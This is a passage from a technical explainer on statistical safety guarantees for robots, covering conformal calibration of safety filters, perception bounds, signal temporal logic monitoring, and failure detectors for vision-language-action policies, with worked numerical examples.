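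ACoFi cut unsafe steps to between a quarter and a seventh of the number with a fixed threshold. Most of the lost performance comes from using any filter, since the fixed threshold had already reduced the number of goals by four-fifths. In a simpler test with random disturbances to speed and steering, Huriot and colleagues recorded 2.4 unsafe steps per run of about 600 steps with ACoFi, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 17.8 without a filter.

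The adaptive update reacts in the same way to a scrape and a serious crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this severity-blindness. Their MPC controller learns to predict h after the next action and plans so that the prediction exceeds an adaptive margin. When the margin fails, the update uses a loss of 1 + βc instead of 1, where c is the severity of the violation from 0 to 1 and β is a weight.

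With a target of ε = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and β = 4, a harmless miss lowers the failure level by 0.045, while a miss with a cost of 0.5 lowers it by 0.145. The average loss can't exceed ε in the long run. If the controller always finds a plan, this limits the frequency of violations to ε and their average cost to ε/(1 + β), or 0.02 in this example. Wu and colleagues report fewer and less costly violations than with the standard update. Because the limits apply to averages, they don't rule out a single serious crash.

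### Bound what the camera sees

Perception errors enter the same inequalities. If the camera can overestimate the gap to the lorry by up to 0.4 metres, a car that measures 12 metres has to assume 11.6. Together with the model error of 0.5 metres per second, this correction reduces the car's speed limit from 5 metres per second to 4.3.

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, bound an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A network first locates keypoints, which are recognisable points on the object, in the image. Conformal prediction then draws a circle or ellipse around each one, so that all the true keypoints fall inside their regions with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The method keeps every pose that would put all the keypoints inside their regions. This set includes the true pose whenever the regions contain all the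 true keypoints, so it has the same 90 per cent coverage. They also compute the largest possible error of an average pose from the set.

In a two-dimensional example, two keypoints on a tool handle are 20 centimetres apart, and the robot's estimate of each position is off by at most 1 centimetre. Its estimate of the handle's midpoint is then off by at most 1 centimetre, and its estimate of the handle's angle by at most about 5.7 degrees. A designer can compare these bounds with the errors the gripper can tolerate.

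To navigate, a robot has to know which space is occupied. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) is about statistical safety assurances for robots that navigate with learned perception. The simplest way to bound perception errors statistically is to enlarge the boxes a detector draws around objects. The score for a scene is the smallest distance by which all the boxes must grow so that each contains its object.

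As with dynamics, a robot that plans with larger boxes takes a different route and sees the room from different places. To allow for this, the designer can score each calibration room by its worst error from any position the robot could reach. If the new room is exchangeable with the calibration rooms, the bound holds along any route. In practice, the designer can check only a sample of positions and may miss the one with the worst error.

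If the detector misses an object, such as a glass table, there is no box to enlarge, so the room's score is infinite. A planner's score is also infinite when the right action never appears among the samples. If the detector misses an object in six of 99 calibration rooms, the designer can promise at most 93 per cent coverage.

A map of occupied space can avoid infinite scores. Suppose a network gives every point in the room a probability of being occupied, and the robot avoids all points above a threshold. Calibration lowers the threshold until the avoided region covers the truly occupied points in enough rooms. Even if the network gives the glass table a probability of only 0.02, its score is finite. But much of the empty floor may also have a probability of 0.02, so a threshold low enough to cover the table would leave the robot nowhere to go.

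### Add the failure budgets

A task fails if the planner chooses a wrong action, the perception bound misses an object or the robot's motion goes outside its bound. Suppose the probabilities of these failures are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most 0.25, so the designer can guarantee that the task succeeds with probability at least 0.75.

The three probabilities must refer to the same unit. If 0.05 is the failure probability for one movement and the task has three movements, motion contributes 0.15 to the total failure probability and the guarantee falls to 0.65. The chances of an unlucky calibration set also add up, so with δ = 0.01 for each of the three modules, the guarantee for the task holds except with probability 0.03.

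Each bound also has to hold when the modules run together. A detector calibrated on a slow robot may do worse when the safety filter brakes hard and the camera tips forward. The proof requires slightly less than full coverage from every module, because only the first failure in a task counts. Perception can fail in at most 5 per cent of all tasks, the planner can fail after correct perception in at most 15 per cent, and motion can fail after both have succeeded in at most 5 per cent. The team can therefore calibrate the modules in that order, each time with the earlier ones running.

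A 90 per cent guarantee allows a total failure probability of 0.10, split among the planner, perception and motion. If the planner gets 0.06 and the other two get 0.02 each, perception and motion each need at least 49 calibration runs, or 228 for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent confidence over the calibration data (δ = 0.01). The team can instead count failures over complete tasks, as Tabbara and colleagues do with their filter, so that failures in the same task count only once.

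## Check a system against a formal specification

To count failures over complete tasks, a team needs a definition of failure that software can apply to any recording. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such definitions. Its formulas set limits on measured quantities, such as distances and speeds, and specify when those limits apply.

Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least two metres from people and reach its dock within 60 seconds. If p is the distance in metres to the nearest person, d is the distance to the dock, and being within one metre counts as docked, the formula is

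φ = always[0, 60] (p ≥ 2) and eventually[0, 60] (d ≤ 1).

STL defines whether a run satisfies this formula and also gives the run a robustness value ρ, the margin by which it meets the requirement. Each basic condition, or predicate, becomes a margin, here p − 2 and 1 − d. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Here is an invented run, recorded every ten seconds.

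| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person, p | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Margin, p − 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Distance to dock, d | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Margin, 1 − d | −19 | −15 | −11 | −7 | −3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The "always" part has a value of 0.6 metres and the "eventually" part 0.8, so ρ is the smaller of the two, 0.6. A positive ρ means the run met the requirement, and a negative ρ means it didn't. Because the calculation only takes minimums and maximums, changing every distance by less than 0.6 metres could not make this run fail.

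Robustness depends on how the designer writes the formula. The docking margin can't exceed one metre, so neither can ρ, even if the robot never comes within ten metres of anyone. If a formula also limits speed, computing ρ means comparing metres with metres per second, so the designer has to choose how to scale one against the other. Rescaling a predicate changes the value of ρ but not its sign.

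This kind of robustness also doesn't measure how close the robot came to missing its deadline. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes a second kind, time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. The robot in the table has docked by 50 seconds, so the whole run could happen ten seconds later and still meet the deadline.

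### Test the whole system before deployment

Some software tools can compute the probability that a system satisfies a formula, but Cairoli and colleagues note that these tools work only for a restricted class of systems and scale poorly. A team can instead test almost any robot statistically.

1. Draw N starting situations at random from those the robot will face, including how people will move.
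2. Run the complete system from each one, with its perception, planner, controller and safety filter.
3. Compute ρ for each run and sort the values from smallest to largest.
4. Take the value at rank ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

This is ordinary conformal prediction with −ρ as the nonconformity score. With 400 runs and ε = 0.05, the bound is the 20th smallest robustness. If that value is 0.25 metres, a new run has at least a 95 per cent probability of meeting the requirement by 0.25 metres or more, averaged over the draw of the 400 runs. For a guarantee that holds for the particular runs recorded, except with probability δ = 0.01, the team has to use the 11th smallest value.

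A positive bound certifies the average success rate over runs drawn from the same source as the tests, but the rate from a particular starting position may be lower.

The team could also ignore the margins and count failures. If at most 10 of 400 runs fail, the usual binomial bound gives a success rate of at least 95 per cent at δ = 0.01. This is the same test as before, because the 11th smallest robustness is positive exactly when at most 10 runs have a robustness of zero or less. Using robustness therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a pass. Either way, the team needs at least 90 runs, and if it does only 90, all of them must succeed.

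The team also learns different things from the two methods. Suppose 3 of the 400 runs fail. The binomial bound rises to about 97.5 per cent, while the robustness bound stays at 95 per cent and gives the margin by which the robot meets the requirement at that level. Two robots with three failures each might have margins of 0.02 and 0.25 metres. If the simulator's distances are wrong by up to 0.2 metres, only the second robot's certificate still holds. Counting failures works better when the requirement has no natural margin, such as delivering a parcel to the right person.

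The marginal version is easier to pass because it needs only the 20th smallest value to be positive, which allows up to 19 failures in 400. With 19 failures, the binomial bound at δ = 0.01 is only about 92 per cent.

### Check a run while it happens

A robot that succeeds in 95 per cent of its test runs can still fail in its current run. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) use the robot's observations so far to check whether the current run is likely to satisfy its formal specification. A forecaster predicts the rest of the run, and conformal prediction accounts for the forecaster's errors in one of two ways.

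Suppose the robot in the table makes this check at 20 seconds. It has recorded the first three columns and forecasts the rest. It predicts that it will pass 2.8 metres from a person at 30 seconds, a margin of 0.8, and stop 0.1 metres from the dock at 50 seconds, a margin of 0.9. The other margins for distance from people are all larger, so the predicted robustness is 0.8.

The direct method calibrates this number. For each calibration run, the software makes the same forecast at 20 seconds and computes

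score = predicted robustness − true robustness.

A positive score means the forecast was too optimistic. With 400 calibration runs and ε = 0.05, the threshold C is the 381st smallest score. If C is 0.5 metres, the lower bound on the robot's true robustness is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The bound is positive, so the software certifies the run. The true value, 0.6, is above the bound.

The indirect method calibrates the forecast positions, then evaluates the formula. It divides ε among the four remaining times, finds a radius for each, and replaces each predicate's margin with its worst value within the radius for that time. Suppose the radii, which cover the combined error in the robot's and the person's positions, are 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 metres.

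- The docking margin at 50 seconds falls from 0.9 to −0.1. It is worse at 60 seconds, so the "eventually" part is worth −0.1.
- The person margin at 30 seconds falls from 0.8 to about 0.1, which is the lowest of the person margins.

The overall bound is −0.1, so the indirect method can't certify the run. But unlike the direct method, which gives only the overall bound, it also shows the reason. The robot will probably keep its distance but may not reach the dock, so a planner could respond by taking a shorter route.

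The person margin falls by more than the radius of 0.5 metres because the positions of the robot and the person can both be wrong in the worst direction. The distance between them can then change by √2 times their combined error, or 0.71 metres. Lindemann and colleagues give this factor as one, which is correct only if one of the two positions is known exactly. Their factor would give a margin of 0.3 metres.

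The proof of the indirect method assumes that the formula contains no "not". Lowering a predicate's margin can then never raise the formula's robustness, so combining the worst-case margins of the predicates gives a worst case for the whole formula. Any formula can be rewritten in this form, for example by replacing "not within two metres" with "at least two metres away".

A run that neither method certifies may still satisfy the specification. To predict a failure with confidence, the designer has to apply the same methods to the opposite formula, "the robot comes within two metres of someone or doesn't dock in time".

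### What a certificate during a run means

It is tempting to read a certificate as a 95 per cent chance that this run will succeed, given what the robot has seen. The theorem is weaker. Lindemann and colleagues say in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional, so the 95 per cent is an average over all runs. What the proof limits is the chance that a run gets a certificate and then fails:

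P(certified and requirement broken) ≤ ε.

If the software certifies only one run in ten, a 5% error rate over all runs allows up to half of the certificates to be wrong (0.05/0.10). Before trusting the certificates, a team should collect fresh runs and count how many of the certified ones fail.

Each calibration also applies to only one checking time. A robot that checks every second needs a score that covers all its checks, such as the largest error over the checking times in a run. The designer also has to fix the failure level ε beforehand. Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest ε at which a run still passes, but a theorem for a fixed ε doesn't cover a value chosen after seeing the forecast.

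### An aircraft and two lane-keeping cars

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The formula required the aircraft to stay above an altitude of 750 for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They trained a neural network on 1,520 runs to forecast altitude, calibrated on 5,680 and tested on 100, with ε = 0.05.

Neither method certified a run that went on to fail. As expected, the indirect method gave lower robustness bounds, because it divides ε by 200. Dividing ε this way requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, and even with 5,680 runs, each radius was the largest error recorded at that step.

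The other tests used the CARLA driving simulator, where two neural-network controllers steered a car round a long left-hand bend. One had learned by imitation and the other used a learned control barrier function. The lane formula required the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first ten seconds. The recovery formula required a car more than 1.25 from the centre to move closer than that within five seconds and then stay closer for five seconds. Each controller had only 200 calibration runs, too few for the indirect method, so the table gives results for the direct method.

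| Test (100 runs each) | Runs with robustness above the bound | Runs certified that then failed |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane | 95 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, lane | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 98 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, recovery | 92 | 2 |

The target for the middle column is 95. Random variation in the test runs and the 200 calibration runs is enough to explain the 92. The last column may make the method look better than it is, because a run without a certificate can't count against it, and these figures don't show how many runs got one.

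Both driving formulas used the same forecaster. When the requirement changes, the team only has to recompute the scores from its stored runs. Earlier monitors that predicted the verdict directly had to be retrained when it changed.

### When the deployed system behaves differently

Teams usually calibrate these monitors in a simulator, so the real robot's runs will come from a somewhat different distribution. Zhao and colleagues use the f-divergence correction described earlier to raise the threshold enough to allow for any shift up to a chosen size. In the direct method, this means using a larger C.

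The correction is harder to combine with the indirect method. The allowed shift must be smaller than the failure probability, and the indirect method divides that probability among the time steps, leaving very little for each. In their robot-arm test, Zhao and colleagues forecast 13 steps with a failure probability of ε = 0.2, or about 0.015 per step. They estimated a shift of 0.076, so the indirect method would have made every radius infinite.

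Two variants avoid the division by giving each run a single score, as with household tasks and pedestrian paths. One uses the largest scaled position error in the run. The other scores the predicates' margins instead, which usually gives a tighter bound because a position error matters only if it brings the robot closer to breaking the requirement. If this second variant deducted 0.5 metres from the delivery robot's person margin at 30 seconds and 0.7 from its docking margin at 50 seconds, the bound would be 0.2, and the designer could still see which part was weakest.

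The arm had to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector and put it down at a target location, moving the box slowly near the inspector. Both variants had coverage above the 80 per cent target after the box's starting position shifted, and both gave higher robustness bounds than the 2023 indirect method. However, Zhao and colleagues left out runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box. A robot can't know in advance that its grasp will succeed, so the guarantee doesn't cover one of the most likely ways for the task to fail.

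*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* extends the approach to teams of robots, using a logic that can also describe which robots are in contact with each other. In the tests, simulated drones flew between 14 obstacles. One drone had to avoid the obstacles, reach the far side in time and always have a link to a drone flying low enough to communicate with an observer on the ground.

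The shift reduced the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2 per cent. For a formula about a single drone, the estimated total variation distance was 0.172, which used up most of the allowed failure probability of 0.2. With 500 calibration runs, accounting for this distance moved the direct method's threshold from the 401st smallest score to the 487th.

The bounds also depend on the forecaster. In a single trial with a 70 per cent target, the direct method's coverage was 78 per cent with a recurrent network, 69 per cent with a convolutional one and 87 per cent with a transformer. Coverage was highest with the transformer because its forecasts were the worst, which made the threshold large and the bounds too low to be informative. Both indirect variants reached 100 per cent coverage with every forecaster, so they were far more conservative than the target required.

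Computing time may decide which method a designer can use. These averages leave out the time that the forecaster itself takes.

| Method | Calibration, 5 drones | One check, 5 drones | One check, 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22.6 s | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| Indirect, from positions | 0.09 s | 3.1 s | 7.8 s |
| Indirect, from predicates | 11.4 s | 0.09 s | 0.19 s |

A drone can travel a long way in three seconds, so the version based on positions is too slow to warn of a collision. It has to search each region for the worst position, while the version based on predicates only subtracts a stored number.

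### Where the formula comes from

Few people who use robots can write temporal logic. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, have language models translate ordinary instructions into linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL has "always", "eventually" and "until", like STL, but its basic statements are simply true or false, with no distances or deadlines in seconds. "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes

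eventually (red box picked up and eventually (in storage and box put down)).

The software builds the formula one piece at a time, and each piece is an operator or a basic statement.

1. It asks a primary language model for the next piece several times and uses the frequency of each answer as its confidence.
2. It forms a conformal prediction set. If the set has one answer, that becomes the next piece.
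3. If the set has several, the software gets a second set from an auxiliary language model and keeps the answers that are in both.
4. If several answers are still left, the user chooses. If the right one is missing, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

A translation is correct if the plans that satisfy the formula are exactly those that carry out the instruction. The method guarantees a correct translation with at least the chosen probability for new instructions from the same source as the calibration set. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates as high as 99 per cent, with a user intervention rate of 0.378 per cent. In one comparison, 36.5 per cent of formulas needed the user's help at least once without the auxiliary model, and 4 per cent did with it.

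Asking fewer questions also gives the user fewer chances to catch a mistake. The third step keeps the right piece only if both sets contain it, so the calibration has to account for either model missing it. If both models misread an instruction in the same way, a wrong piece may be the only one left, and the software then adds it without asking.

Even a correct translation keeps the flaws of the original sentence. "Keep away from people and go to the dock" leaves out the distance and the deadline, so someone still has to supply them, such as two metres and 60 seconds. The literal meaning can also allow behaviour nobody wanted. A robot arm told to move slowly near the inspector can comply by never going near the inspector, which is why Zhao and colleagues' formula separately requires it to show the box.

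The translation guarantee also doesn't cover what the robot does next. The planner may find no plan that satisfies the formula, or the arm may drop the box. A camera error that confuses one shelf with another may also cause the software to treat "in storage" as true when it is false, and a monitor that uses the same camera will make the same error. If the translation is right with probability 99 per cent and the robot satisfies a correct formula with probability 95 per cent, then by the union bound both happen with probability at least 94 per cent, provided the tests used formulas like the ones that users' instructions produce.

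Some tasks can't practically be written as a formal specification. For example, it is hard to define a neatly folded shirt in terms of distances and deadlines, so a robot that folds shirts needs alarms that work without a formula.

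## Detect when a learned policy is failing

A shirt-folding robot usually runs a learned policy, which maps camera images to movements. Even without a formula for a good fold, the team can record how the policy behaves when a fold goes well and raise an alarm when a new episode looks different. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that also take an instruction as input. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for VLA models, puts their success rates at 80 to 90 per cent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

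### Fit a band to successful episodes

The detector computes a failure score at every moment, and a higher score is more suspicious. The score rises and falls even in a successful episode because some steps are harder than others. For example, grasping a sleeve is harder than reaching for it. Functional conformal prediction therefore calibrates a threshold that changes over time.

1. Run the policy, keep the successful episodes and split them into two groups.
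2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ_t at each time t and a width s_t, such as the typical spread.
3. For each episode in the second group, find the largest scaled excess, R = max over t of (score_t − μ_t)/s_t.
4. Rank these values in the usual way to get q, and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds μ_t + q × s_t.

This invented example has four calibration episodes and ε = 0.2, so the rank is 5 × 0.8 = 4 and q is the largest value, 1.6.

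| | Start | Reach | Grasp | Place | Largest scaled excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Width | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Episode A | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Episode B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| Episode C | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Episode D | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Upper band | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.46 | |
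| New episode | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 2.2 |

The new episode triggers an alarm at the last step, where its score of 0.52 is above the band. A constant threshold calibrated on the same four episodes would be 0.66, the highest score in any of them, and would not have triggered an alarm.

A successful episode stays under the band the whole time if and only if its largest scaled excess is at most q. The proof is therefore the same as for the weighted episode scores used for household tasks, and it shows that a new successful episode from the same source triggers an alarm with probability at most ε. The second group must meet the usual minimum size for a calibration set.

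*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures deviations from the mean in both directions, so an episode with unusually low scores can also widen the band. The wider band preserves the guarantee but makes the alarm less sensitive.

### False alarms and missed failures

The band limits only false alarms in successful episodes, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy the guarantee and still miss every failure.

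The guarantee also does not give the chance that an alarm is right. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes and 5 per cent of them fail. If the detector raises false alarms in 10 per cent of the successes and catches 80 per cent of the failures, it raises 95 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so about 30 per cent of its alarms are right.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
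| Episode succeeds | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30 per cent. *SAFE* describes a score outside the band as grounds for declaring a failure with nominal confidence 1 − ε, which would be 90 per cent here. That figure refers to the successful episodes that stay under the band, but it is easy to misread as the chance that an alarm is right. If half the episodes failed, the same detector would be right in 89 per cent of its alarms. Many test sets have a failure rate close to that, so a detector that looks reliable in a paper may mostly interrupt successful episodes on a robot that seldom fails.

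To limit missed failures, the team needs recordings of failures. It computes the largest scaled excess for each one and sets the threshold low enough that most of these values exceed it. With 19 recorded failures, for example, a threshold at the fourth smallest value would catch a new failure of the same kind with probability at least 80 per cent. If this threshold is lower than the one from the successful episodes, no single threshold meets both limits and the team needs a better score.

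Failures are hard to collect. A robot that fails 5 per cent of the time takes about 380 episodes to produce 19 failures. A guarantee of 95 per cent detection with δ = 0.01 needs 90 failures, or about 1,800 episodes. Provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and Römer and colleagues add that the range of possible failures is too large to cover with labelled examples.

### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions

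Several detectors therefore learn only from successes. One is FAIL-Detect, built by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues in 2025, which trains a generative model on the policy's internal summaries of camera images from successful episodes. The model can convert an image summary back into random noise. A score called logpZO measures how far the result is from typical noise, and if it is far, the scene is probably unfamiliar. *SAFE* reports that logpZO was one of the two best scores in FAIL-Detect's comparison, which covered only single-task policies.

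A policy may still work well in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a new tablecloth. FIPER, the failure detector built by Römer and colleagues, therefore raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses random network distillation, the other top-scoring method in FAIL-Detect's comparison. This method trains one network to imitate a fixed random one, and CURE also uses it to judge how familiar a task is. In FIPER, the fixed network has four layers, and the trained network is slightly larger and learns from image summaries from successful episodes.

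To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of possible movements from the policy. It divides the space around the robot into cells and, for each future step, computes the entropy of the gripper's position across the samples. Variance would be misleading here because it can be high even when the policy is only choosing between two options. For example, if a policy picks up a mug from the left or the right equally often, its samples lie far apart but fall into two cells, so the entropy is only 1 bit. Samples spread evenly over 16 cells would have an entropy of 4 bits.

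FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd moment is less likely to trigger an alarm. Because both scores have to exceed their bands, the alarm can't go off more often than one based on either score alone, and the limit ε still holds.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped piece) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They changed object sizes, positions and other details to cause failures. The table shows averages over the five tasks and ten values of ε from 1 to 10 per cent. Alarm times are shares of the maximum episode length and cover only the failures that FIPER detected.

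| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successes | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Time-varying, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The paper's main results come from the last row. That version detects most failures early, but on the robot that fails 5 per cent of the time, only about 12 per cent of its alarms would be correct. With the conformal band, about 19 per cent would be correct.

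Even the conformal band gave more false alarms than the highest ε allows, probably in part because the successful test episodes included altered scenes. The calibration also didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because Römer and colleagues trained the unfamiliarity score on the same episodes they used to set the thresholds. For the real tasks they had only ten successful episodes, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

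FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for logpZO and 68 per cent for STAC, an earlier method that checks whether consecutive plans agree where they overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all three figures may be somewhat too high.

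Waiting for both signals also delays the alarm. In rope folding, the entropy score alone raised alarms 13 per cent of the way through the task, with a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent. FIPER, which waits for both signals, raised them 33 per cent of the way through, with a balanced accuracy of 85 per cent.

### Read the policy's internal features

At each step, SAFE feeds the features from the VLA model's last layer, just before they become an action, to a small network that outputs a failure score. One version scores each step separately with a two-layer network and adds up the scores. The other uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Training requires both successful and failed episodes, with one label for each episode. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond. Some other detectors draw ten action samples, which made one VLA model 1.5 times slower and another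 2.2 times slower.

The tests used OpenVLA and π₀, both from 2024, and π₀-FAST, from 2025. The researchers trained SAFE on some tasks and held out others. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the step-by-step version. AUC is the percentage chance that a random failed episode gets a higher score than a random successful one, so guessing would give 50.

| VLA model and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
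|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π₀-FAST, simulated household tasks | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π₀, simulated household tasks | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π₀, replicas of real robot scenes | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

Over the four simulated settings, the average for new tasks was 78.0, compared with 71.0 for logpZO. The best other method, which measures distances to stored features, averaged 73.9. On the real arm, with 13 varied tasks such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, the result for new tasks wasn't far above chance. The researchers suggest that failures in such varied tasks have less in common.

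Episode length can make a detector look better than it is. The simulated household tasks end when the robot succeeds or time runs out, so every failed episode lasts the maximum time. A detector that only counted the seconds would separate failures from successes perfectly. *SAFE* therefore compares all episodes of a task at the length of the shortest one. Römer and colleagues found the same problem in methods that add up scores over a whole episode, because these methods recognised failures mainly by their length.

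In the household simulator, SAFE had predicted 40 per cent of π₀-FAST's failures by the end of the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected a difficult task or scene. Such a warning can help a person decide whether to let the robot try, but it doesn't identify a mistake.

### Apply a band to new tasks

A VLA model can attempt tasks that are not in the calibration data. If a band calibrated on familiar tasks is applied to a new one, exchangeability no longer holds, so the limit on false alarms is no longer guaranteed. On new tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three. None of the methods it was compared with stayed on target in every setting either.

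Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a larger test of this kind. Their detector needs no training. It makes four copies of the VLA model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and measures how much the actions from the original and the copies disagree. For each of four groups of simulated tasks, they calibrated a threshold on 50 successful episodes with ε = 0.05, then applied it unchanged to scenes with moved objects, new surroundings or altered objects. They kept the threshold constant over time because a shift can change how fast the robot works, and a time-varying band would then compare the wrong moments. They state that the guarantee covers only successes in the original conditions.

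Across 6,000 shifted episodes, the detector's balanced accuracy averaged 76 per cent, ranging from 61 to 91 per cent across the 12 combinations of task group and shift. Random network distillation averaged 63 per cent. But on a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and was then given a black one, random network distillation scored higher, at 91 per cent against 83. Lee and Har suggest that an unfamiliar scene is a better sign of failure in a narrow, single-task setting, though their test on the real arm had only 50 episodes.

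The team can also try to anticipate the shift. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds clutter and distracting objects to familiar scenes, rewords the instructions, and runs the policy again. It uses these episodes to train a SAFE-style detector and calibrate the detector's band. The combination improved on SAFE in all four settings tested, and changing both scenes and wording worked better than changing only one.

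Their results also show that comparing detectors only with each other can be misleading. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures detected, and average it over values of ε from 0.1 to 0.9. On a real arm with π₀, SAFECAST scored 0.54 and SAFE 0.41. A detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73, because more than half the test episodes failed. With π₀-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

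Rajaprakash and colleagues say that adding altered episodes doesn't restore exchangeability, since the shifts a robot meets in deployment may differ from the ones they created. Even if the shifts match, the limit on the false alarm rate holds only on average over the calibration mix, so false alarms can still be concentrated in cluttered scenes.

### Find when the failure begins

SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed episode as part of the failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and drops it ten seconds later, the detector learns to treat the correct grasp as a sign of failure. Two methods from 2026 try to separate the normal part of a failed episode from the failure itself.

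*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) relies on people to mark the moment when the robot first goes wrong. To reduce the labelling they must do, it first trains the detector on rough labels computed from the robot's actions, counting disagreement between consecutive plans and unusually large movements as evidence of failure. People then label only the 15 per cent of episodes about which the detector is most uncertain.

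They trained on three simulated household tasks and tested on seven others. The table shows the AUC of the better version of each detector for telling normal moments from failing ones in the new tasks.

| VLA model | FailureSpot | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 90.5 | 76.6 |
| π₀-FAST | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| OpenVLA | 66.5 | 67.7 |

OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so the rough labels can't be based on disagreement between overlapping plans. FailureSpot scored only 56, close to chance, when judging whole episodes with OpenVLA.

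SAFE also did worse here at judging whole episodes than in the original tests. With OpenVLA, the step-by-step version's score on new tasks fell from 73.5 to 54.5. The original tests used seven of the ten household tasks for training and this one used three, so how well SAFE transfers may depend heavily on the number of training tasks.

The rough labels alone were worse than guessing for π₀, with an AUC of 30.7 for moments in new tasks. A likely reason is that π₀ often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp. Its plans then agree with each other, so a score based on inconsistency can miss the failure. π₀-FAST more often swings its arm about, which produces the inconsistent actions that such scores are meant to detect.

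*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the start of a failure without labels for individual moments. Its training rule requires the highest failure score in a failed episode to exceed the highest in a successful one. The rule also finds the sharpest rise in a failed episode's score and requires the average score after that point to be higher than the average before it.

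On new tasks for a real arm, this detector's balanced accuracy was 91 per cent for handling cubes and 97 per cent for kitchen tasks, compared with 80 and 88 per cent for SAFE. In simulation, it reached 84 per cent and took a millisecond per step, while a vision-language model that watched the video reached 71 per cent and took 2.3 seconds. These results are averages over false-alarm targets of 15, 20 and 25 per cent. For the robot that fails in 50 of 1,000 episodes, a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would mean 190 false alarms in the 950 successful episodes. Even if the detector caught all 50 failures, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

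### Leave enough time to respond

After an alarm, the robot can stop, switch to a fallback controller or ask a person to take over. If the robot in the 1,000-episode example stops at every alarm, it avoids 40 failures but abandons 95 tasks that it would have finished. Stopping makes sense only if one failure does more harm than abandoning about 2.4 tasks. If the robot instead pauses and asks for help, a person has to check 135 episodes but may be able to save all 40 failing tasks, and the other 95 are only delayed.

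The person needs enough time to prevent the damage. Suppose a task lasts up to 20 seconds and the alarm comes 47 per cent of the way through, at 9.4 seconds, which is FIPER's average with the conformal band. If the robot would drop a plate at 12 seconds, 2.6 seconds remain. An arm can stop in that time, but someone who has to walk over from another room will be too late, so the robot should pause first and then ask. If pausing is dangerous, for example because the robot is holding a pan over a flame, it needs a fallback that puts the pan down safely.

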